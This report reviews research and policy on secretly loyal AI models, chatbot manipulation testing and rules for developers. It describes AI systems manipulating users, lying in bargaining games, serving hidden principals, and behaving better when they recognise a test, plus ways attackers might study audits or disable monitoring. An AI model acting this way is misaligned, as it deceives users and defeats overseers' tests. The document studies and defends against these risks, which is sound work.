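Some harmful examples don't look suspicious, so screening can also miss them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where each piece of data came from, including which model wrote any synthetic text, because a compromised model could pass on its loyalty through the data it generates. They also suggest testing the filter by adding samples it should catch. If it misses them, someone may have tampered with it.

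### Checking the finished model

Auditors who suspect that a model is loyal to a particular principal can test for it. They might ask the model to assess the same contract twice, once with the company they suspect it favors as the bidder and once with a similar company, and check whether it rates the first company higher. Without the second company, called a *matched control*, an auditor could mistake a general tendency to praise large companies for loyalty to one of them.

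Kwon considers the limited number of plausible principals an advantage for defenders, although each one requires tests across many situations. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and AI executives, and another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training.

A computer could handle a list of even 2,000 names, but the results would be hard to interpret. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 25 candidates will produce about one false alarm and 2,000 will produce about 100. An ordinary model may also treat two people differently because their public records differ. Tests can also miss a loyalty, either because its principal is not on the list or because the model rarely acts on it. If the loyalty affects one relevant conversation in 1,000, a test of 100 conversations has only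 about a 10% chance of including an example.

Inspecting a model's internals might reveal a loyalty it has not yet acted on. Kwon suggests that a model with a broad loyalty would have to give the principal's interests a special status and consider opportunities to serve them, even when it decided against acting. Both could leave traces. But a large model contains detailed information about every well-known government and company, and a commenter on Kwon's essay points out that this is not a sign of loyalty, so investigators have to distinguish information about what someone wants from an intention to provide it.

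Present tools for inspecting a model's internals cannot reliably find hidden loyalties. On one AuditBench model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's successes from one run in 16 to eight, but two black-box tools reached 15. Inspection may also work less well on a narrow loyalty, which might operate more like a reflex and involve little reasoning about the principal.

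Developers and customers can limit the damage a hidden loyalty could do, even if no audit can rule one out. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging and checking what a deployed model does, restricting it to well-defined tasks and isolating it from important systems. The monitoring tools should come from an independent source, because an insider who could tamper with a model might also be able to tamper with the developer's monitoring tools.

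One way to check a model independently is to compare its answers with those of models from other companies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a principal who compromised one company's model would probably not have compromised the others, so a discrepancy between them could expose the loyalty. This works best on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. Models with no hidden loyalty can disagree about foreign policy for many reasons, and a monitor could easily miss slightly slanted advice.

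Products from different companies may also share the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues warn that this would happen if several military suppliers all used one company's AI to build their products. The same could happen if one developer trained its model on another's outputs, as Musk has testified that xAI did with OpenAI's.

### How urgent the problem is

Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties a neglected threat that deserves its own research. Researchers who study backdoors mostly assume a fixed cue and response, and those who study accidental goals do not look for a principal, meaning someone whose interests the model serves. Banerjee and Aarne also think that companies and governments give too little attention to tampering. The research organisation RAND has a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for preventing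 secret changes to a model. Part of the reason for this neglect may be that outages cost a company money immediately, while a hidden loyalty costs it nothing until someone discovers it.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* accepts that the risk will probably become serious within a few years, but argues that it is easier to defend against than goals that arise by accident. It gives five reasons:

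- Defenders may be able to study how an attacker would create a loyalty and learn to recognise the signs.
- An attacker would probably have to give instructions to an AI research system, and human messages are easier to monitor than the work of a very capable AI.
- Different companies' models are unlikely to have the same secret loyalty.
- Catching an attacker makes it harder for that person to try again, whereas accidental flaws can return whenever a company trains a new model.
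- There are only so many plausible principals to test for.

The first reason is weak, as the essay admits, because it shows only that a detection method might exist. The second depends on who controls the logs. A company could monitor an engineer's messages to its AI systems, but an executive might be able to turn off the monitoring or use an unmonitored system. The fourth applies better to an employee, who can lose their job or go to prison, than to a foreign state, which can recruit someone else.

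The comparison with accidental flaws also leaves out an advantage for attackers, who can study the tests that might reveal a loyalty they plant. Defenders therefore have some reason to keep parts of their audits private, and to change them. On balance, the defenders' advantages still seem real, especially the chance to trace a deliberate change to a person. But they exist only if companies keep trustworthy records, restrict their own executives and pay for independent checks, and the essay does not express confidence that the leading companies do.

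Time matters because some of these measures are hard to add after a loyalty is discovered. A company cannot reconstruct records it never kept, and may not know which of its earlier models it can trust to help investigate. Comparing companies' models may also become less useful because, according to the essay, one developer will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest, leaving no comparable model to check its work. Outsiders would then depend heavily on that company's own records and staff, which strengthens the case for legally required audits and whistleblower protection.

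## Testing models for manipulation

Testers can detect manipulation without knowing its cause, by measuring what the model does and how it affects people. The same test can therefore catch manipulation that came from an insider, a carelessly designed reward or the training text. An audit for hidden loyalties has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether someone planted a goal in the model.

Such tests measure propensity and efficacy. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative methods, and it corresponds to process harm. *Efficacy* is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to the model, and it is a proxy for outcome harm. A model can score high on either measure and low on the other. For example, a chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty in every reply may only irritate them.

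### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that measured both. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

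- With *explicit steering*, participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative methods.
- With *non-explicit steering*, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The third group read information cards with one-sided arguments and did not use the model.

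After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, participants gave their opinion again and then had a chance to act on it. In the public policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake an extra $1 bonus on their choice, believing the bonus could double or halve. In health, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

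The table shows what share of the people who initially opposed the view they then heard changed sides. It also shows what share of all participants committed money.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
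| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. In finance, 153 people who read cards changed sides and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. With explicit steering, 327 changed sides and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is therefore 3.4. It was 2.1 in public policy and 1.4 in health.

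The model had its largest effects in finance, where it influenced both people's beliefs and what they did with their money more than the cards did, under either set of instructions. In public policy, it changed more minds than the cards and got more people to sign a petition (about 40% against 34%), but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only explicit steering made people more likely to change sides, and neither version of the model had a clear effect on what they did. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted supplement, non-explicit steering strengthened the preference for it less often than the cards did (50% against 58%).

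The cards may explain part of this pattern. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and these changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, discussing the funds helped people engage with the technical details. If so, part of the study's largest effect came from learning rather than manipulation. A fourth group talking to a model that openly argued for one side would have helped to separate the two effects.

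Results also varied by country. Those from India differed significantly from those from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only five of 14. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to a next step on health and public policy, even though fewer of them became surer of their views. The researchers adapted the policies, funds and sums of money to each country, which may explain some of the differences. Either way, a developer can't assume that test results from the US will hold in India.

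### More manipulation without more persuasion

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply in the public policy experiments for eight methods:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against an out-group
- casting doubt on other people or institutions
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

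It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. If every reply had the same, independent chance of including one, a conversation with five replies would include at least one 84% of the time with explicit steering and 37% with non-explicit steering. The non-explicit result matters more for ordinary products, because a shop that gives its chatbot a sales target and tells it to be honest has written much the same kind of prompt.

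Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies on public policy, but it did not detectably change more minds there, since the difference between 49% and 46% is within chance. It was more effective on some measures in finance and health, but the researchers counted manipulative methods only in public policy. They conclude that how often a model uses manipulative methods does not consistently predict how well it changes people's minds or behavior.

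Results also varied by method. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on institutions. This doesn't show that appealing to fear made people harder to persuade, because the model may have done it when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested.

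The counts are approximate. The AI judge was right on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult ones, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary people agreed with the experts even less. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably still too wide for such errors to explain.

A developer therefore needs to measure both how often a model's replies are manipulative and how much they change people's opinions. A developer who only counts manipulative replies could approve a model that gives very few of them but misleads people effectively with those few. If the developer measures only changes of opinion, a model that constantly tries and fails to frighten its users could also be approved.

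### What researchers cannot ethically test

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so participants could lose no more than a small bonus. The results therefore cannot show whether the same model could persuade someone to give up their savings. People might be more careful with larger sums, but someone in debt might be easier to persuade than a volunteer who can spare the bonus.

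The study also leaves out mental health, companionship and romance, and any attempt to exploit a particular person's weaknesses. Training on user feedback seems most dangerous in these settings. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model learned to encourage harm among the few users who depended on it. Researchers have good reason to exclude such people from an experiment on manipulation. The study's conversations were also short, whereas someone may talk to a companion app every day for a year.

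The researchers did not let participants leave the browser window, to stop them from discovering that the organisations were fictitious. This restriction could have exaggerated the model's influence, because outside the laboratory someone considering an investment can look it up or ask a friend.

### Fixed benchmarks and simulated users

No developer could repeat nine experiments on thousands of people for every update, so most testing uses cheaper methods. One is the fixed benchmark, a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues released in 2025, tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics to keep users talking. It scores a single reply to each prompt, so it can compare many models quickly, but it cannot detect pressure that builds over a conversation. PersuSafety uses longer exchanges to check whether a model refuses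 unethical persuasion tasks.

Benchmarks of this kind measure only a model's propensity to manipulate, because they involve no person whose mind could change. They also cover only the situations their designers thought of, which is why standard sycophancy tests missed models that manipulated only vulnerable users.

Simulated users make longer conversations practical. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play participants with different levels of expertise and resistance. With these users, 64.5% of Gemini's replies were manipulative under explicit steering and 22.3% without it, more than twice the rates with real people. When Gemini was told only to help the user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

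The simulated users may have drawn out more manipulation by behaving unlike people. The researchers could also give the model harsher instructions because no real users could be harmed. The two kinds of steering still ranked in the same order in simulation as in the human experiments. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to compare two versions of a model, but it doesn't reliably show how often either would manipulate real users.

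### Six games and no consistent ranking

A third approach puts models in a game where the truth is recorded, so a simple program can score what they do. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran 13,590 such scenarios with six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Game | Temptation | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstate how much it values a shared resource | Share of claims more than 10% too high |
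| Debate | Win AI jurors over to a false claim | Change in the jurors' beliefs |
| Village | Keep tokens that would help the group | Share of tokens kept |
| Sales | Hide a product's faults | Share of misleading or false answers |
| Committee | Favour a candidate it has secret ties to | Extra points for that candidate |
| Inbox | Hide emails on a topic the operator dislikes | Extra share of those emails kept from the user |

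The researchers varied the incentive, the difficulty (how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed), and the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. They then ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five games and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The average across the ten pairs of games was 0.055. For example, the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative seller.

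Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. With only six models, any one of these correlations could easily be chance, but a strong general tendency should have made the average much higher. A better objection is that the games measure different things. The debate score measures how persuasive a model is when its role is to argue for a falsehood, which is closer to efficacy than to propensity. A model that keeps its tokens in the village game is selfish but hasn't necessarily misled anyone. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between rankings, and games that all counted false statements might produce more consistent results. Either way, a good score in one task currently gives a developer little evidence about how the model will do in another.

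The causes of manipulation also differed between games. In bargaining, each side states how much it values 100 tokens and receives a share in proportion. A player whose true value is 10, facing an honest opponent who says 30, gets 25 tokens by telling the truth and 75 by claiming 90. With a penalty of 250 for misstatements, a player can never gain by lying, and five of the models almost stopped. The sixth, Llama 3.3, lied about as often with the penalty as without it. The instructions had the most effect in the village game, while the difficulty of the task had the most effect in the debate, sales and committee games. A test that gave a model only good products to sell would therefore tend to understate how often it misleads buyers.

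Zaman and colleagues think the dividing line is whether a model misrepresents its own future actions or misrepresents facts. They predicted that the inbox game would belong to the first group and that its results would depend more on instructions than on difficulty, and they did. The evidence for the general rule is still thin, because their test of the difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.106, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

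They also found that incentives built into a game's rules, like the bargaining penalty, had more effect than incentives the prompt merely described, which they call inert. This was true on average, but Gemini and Grok responded to the described incentive in the inbox game about as strongly as the average model responded to the one built into the committee game. None of these incentives involved training, so writing "you earn commission on every sale" in a prompt doesn't show what a model would learn from thousands of rewarded sales.

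### What developers check before release

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a formal threshold for manipulation in September of that year. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing a model that reaches this level, the company needs a written case that its safeguards are adequate. The framework calls the threshold exploratory and attaches no number to it, so it isn't clear what size of effect in an experiment like Akbulut and colleagues' would cross it.

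The company used their methods to test Gemini 3 Pro before release, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation among other risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained at the time, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, that Google described many of its tests for the model without giving the results. The study published four months later addresses much of that complaint for manipulation.

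OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. The first version listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, but version 2 (2025) tracks only the other three. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

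Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that persuasion is no longer even a research category, the label for risks that OpenAI is still learning to measure. This criticism seems fair because OpenAI itself describes the Model Spec as partly a target, not a claim that its models already behave that way. Tests are needed to check whether models meet that target, but under version 2 of the framework, no result on persuasion, however bad, would trigger its safeguards.

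Anthropic has published results on manipulation, mostly by people who misuse its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The company tested a version with reduced safety training to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. That version did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Compared with its predecessor, the ordinary Opus 5.5 did worse on safety in long conversations about influence operations and about the same on election integrity, but it was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, also has a section on malicious influence campaigns, as Mowshowitz shows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

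Google's threshold and Anthropic's influence test both concern someone who sets out to use a model against other people. They are less informative about a chatbot that has learned to manipulate its own users because training rewarded it for their approval or the time they spent with it. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment is more relevant to this case because it looks for deception and other misaligned behaviour by the model itself. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that such behaviour was rare in Claude Mythos 5.

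### Models that recognise a test

A low rate of bad behaviour is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Based on the model's internal activity during automated audits, Anthropic judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

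A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Nobody has shown that manipulation responds in the same way as cheating. But the test used by Zaman and colleagues, with an invented product that has an obvious defect and a buyer who reads out five set questions, must look a lot like a test, and they did not measure whether their models noticed.

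### When the reward changes after release

A test result describes the policy that was tested. If the developer later changes the reward and trains the model further, the policy changes, and the old result may be very weak evidence of how the new policy behaves.

Suppose a chatbot manipulates users in 0.3% of its replies. A test of 1,000 replies has about a 5% chance of finding no manipulation, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a rate that high. The company then adds a reward for longer conversations, and manipulative replies now score one point more than the others. With the penalty β at 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of such a reply by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the rate from 0.3% to 31%. Training cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never produces, but a test of ordinary size cannot establish that manipulation is completely absent.

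Company rules may not require a new test at that point. Google DeepMind's framework requires another full assessment of a later version of a released model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better, and the company believes this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The company also checks for such improvements after further training, and may run lighter versions of its risk tests. But a reward for longer conversations could make a model more manipulative without making it more capable. Gemini 3 Pro had the same abilities in both of Akbulut and colleagues' steering conditions, but changing only its instructions more than tripled its manipulative replies.

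A better trigger for retesting would be any change to the reward, the feedback data or the weight on each signal. The developer could run the old and new versions through the same simulated conversations, focusing on situations where the new reward is highest, such as when a user tries to say good night. The absolute rates of manipulation would be unreliable, but a sharp rise between versions would still be a warning. The test should also use a measure that isn't part of the reward, since OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train it. Even if the rates don't rise, the developer still has to consider how effective the manipulation is, because a model can become more persuasive without using the methods being tested more often. Outside testers have a harder job because the developer may not announce that the reward has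 changed.

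## Rules and outside checks on developers

A developer can change a chatbot's reward without telling anyone outside the company. Users may notice the answers have become warmer or more insistent, but they can only guess why. Outsiders can check on the developer by requiring it to disclose what it does, banning certain results, inspecting its work or protecting employees who report problems. Most existing rules deal with finished models or a company's safety procedures, and few cover the reward signal.

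### Writing down what the reward is

Developers often publish a *model card*, which describes a model at the time of its release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different document, which would describe what a system is optimising for and which its designers would keep revising for as long as people used the system. A Reward Report has six sections. The last column shows what an imaginary company might write after deciding to train its chatbot on users' ratings.

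| Section | What it covers | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward was in use | In use from 24 April |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, and measures watched but left out of it | Thumbs up are in the reward; sycophancy is watched separately |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can contest what it does | Users can report flattery to a named team |
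| Implementation | How the designer built the reward and scaled its parts | Weight on thumbs data raised from 10% to 40% |
| Evaluation | Test results, and how far to trust them | The user trial also counts thumbs up, so it is weak evidence |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, and a log of changes | Revise early if sycophancy rises by a fifth |

The entry on evaluation describes the flaw in OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff already had the information described there, and putting it in one document might have led a reviewer to question the test.

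The template also has a place for any measure that designers used to tune the system but left out of the reward. A description of the reward alone would miss, for example, that a company trained several versions of a chatbot and kept whichever sold most.

A system can alter its surroundings in ways its designers did not plan for and could rarely have predicted. For example, a recommender that favours clickbait changes the headlines that editors write. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) therefore want designers to keep a log of how the system and its surroundings change.

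Gilbert and colleagues wrote their main example with help from the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 to learn from its users' feedback. The example raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public use. Their other examples cover a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic simulation. All of these are researchers' demonstrations, and the leading chatbot developers do not appear to have adopted the format.

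No regulator requires a Reward Report. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) names certification as the long-term goal, with standardised reports as part of the procedure for approving a system in a particular field. Without an outside check, a Reward Report depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. It could help a careful company catch its own mistakes, but a designer who had planted a secret loyalty in the system would leave it out of the report.

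### Published specifications

Several large developers publish a model specification, which describes the behaviour they want but not the reward they use to train it. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis, and from treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. The January 2026 version allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It also directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power.

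These rules address manipulation by both the system and its designer, and outsiders can test a model against them. For example, a user who catches ChatGPT promoting OpenAI's products can cite the sentence that forbids it.

A specification cannot show which rewards the developer used. OpenAI rewards agreement with its Model Spec alongside several other signals, including whether users like the answer. It could shift weight between these signals so that training rewards flattery, without changing the published document.

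OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update. A model with a narrow secret loyalty could also follow its developer's specification in almost every conversation that anyone examined.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. It applies to a system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a regulator has to establish the following:

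1. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. They lead someone to take a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
3. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" matter for reinforcement learning because a system may learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, such a system can still count as using purposefully manipulative techniques, for instance if it learned to game human feedback during training.

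Article 5's harm condition excludes much of what researchers call manipulation. A chatbot that encouraged a pharmacist to steal medicine, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulation, would probably meet the condition. A companion app that hinted at a secret to keep someone talking for another ten minutes probably would not, even if it did so every night. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, Article 5 requires actual or likely outcome harm, and process harm is not enough.

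The condition about decisions is also hard to prove for any one person, because nobody can observe what that person would have decided without the chatbot. Randomised experiments such as Akbulut and colleagues' could help, because they show how many more people change their minds than in a comparison group, and the law requires only that harm be reasonably likely.

A separate ban, with the same condition about harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The model that Williams and colleagues trained singled out users whom its notes described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Neither trait is on the list, so a regulator would have to rely on the general ban or connect the trait to a listed one.

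The bans have applied since February 2025 and the fines since August of that year. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and the meaning of terms such as "appreciably" and "significant" will stay uncertain until regulators and courts have applied them to more cases.

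Annex XI, a less famous part of the Act, addresses the reward more directly. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for", and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Of the legal duties discussed here, this one most resembles a Reward Report. But the public does not see the documentation, and a company could say its model is optimised for "helpfulness, honesty and safety", which would be true but almost useless. For a useful answer, the AI Office would have to ask for the weights on each signal and the instructions to raters.

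The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This fits a covert influence campaign better than a chatbot that has learned to flatter individual users, though a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might qualify because it reaches so many people.

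Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each such model, including the model's specification and system prompt. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

### American consumer protection

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. New York has a similar law.

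An early draft of the California bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision. A company may still reward its companion chatbot for longer conversations, as long as it displays the warnings.

The FTC can act more broadly, because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain, among other things, how they make money from people's engagement with companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

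The FTC can in principle subpoena reward weights, rater instructions and the emails in which staff argued about them. It doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe, but it usually investigates after a product has reached the public, and what it looks for depends on who runs the agency. Its proposal on chatbots with "ideological objectives" suggests that the same powers that could reveal that a developer rewarded a model for engagement could also be used to punish developers for their chatbots' political views.

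### State laws on the largest models

California's SB 53 was the first American state law specifically on the safety of *frontier models*, the largest and most capable ones. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

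The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out nearly all the manipulation that researchers have measured. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in carrying out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

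Theft includes "theft by false pretense", the part of the definition closest to manipulation, so a chatbot that defrauded people on a huge scale might count. A chatbot that used guilt and flattery to talk 100,000 customers into wasting $500 each would not, because high-pressure selling is not usually theft and the total loss of $50 million would be only a twentieth of the threshold.

SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning only in its rule for adding up the computing power used in training. It does not require developers to record or disclose their reward. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but it decides what counts, using a method described in its own framework. It could raise the weight on user approval in its reward and conclude that the change was too small to report.

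The law is more useful against insiders. A company's framework must explain how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, including by its own people. This would cover an engineer who secretly trained a loyalty into a model. It would not obviously cover a chief executive who ordered the same change, because the company could say the executive had authorised it. The company also has to report an unauthorised modification to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury.

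New York's law, in force from January 2027, uses almost the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. It also requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, which might help auditors looking for a hidden loyalty by giving them some names to test for.

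The maximum fine under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Supporters and critics of these laws disagree about who would notice a breach. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Under this approach, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from employees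 and the attorney general's suspicions.

ARI's argument is stronger for now. SB 53 gives state officials summaries but does not create a team of inspectors, so officials have little to check a false summary against. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. How useful these audits are for detecting manipulation will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework for catastrophic risk, they could complete a thorough audit without checking how the reward is defined.

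### Auditors by New Year's Eve

In December 2026 the White House published deadlines for its accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor and set up an internal safety team by 31 December. Minimum standards for technical controls are due by the end of January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

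The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will hire its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Bank auditors have the same problem, but the law sets out what they must check and punishes false accounts. A September 2026 letter to the Senate, which ARI (2026) published with other organisations, argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose, and called for mandatory, independent audits.

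Three bills before Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would require outside testing. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before any release of an advanced model |
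| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for some harm |

The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the best chance of seeing the reward used to train a model, because its evaluators would work inside the company and test models before even staff used them. The act would also let the government limit the "inputs" to developing a frontier model, but that provision concerns the pace of progress, and applying it to feedback data would be a stretch.

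The draft's liability rule would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A user manipulated by a chatbot might not count as a third party. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, though an earlier proposal might have. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) recounts. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could displace three state laws on frontier developers. On 23 July the two representatives introduced the draft's core as the original FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves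 at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

### Employees who report problems

Often only someone inside the company can notice a troubling reward. FPF's *California's SB 53* lists stronger whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions. The law bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

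The protection has the same gap as the rest of the law. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an xAI tutor who objected to the company's instructions on "woke ideology" would probably not qualify. A general California law also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. But rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking is usually legal, so someone who reported it might have no protection under either law.

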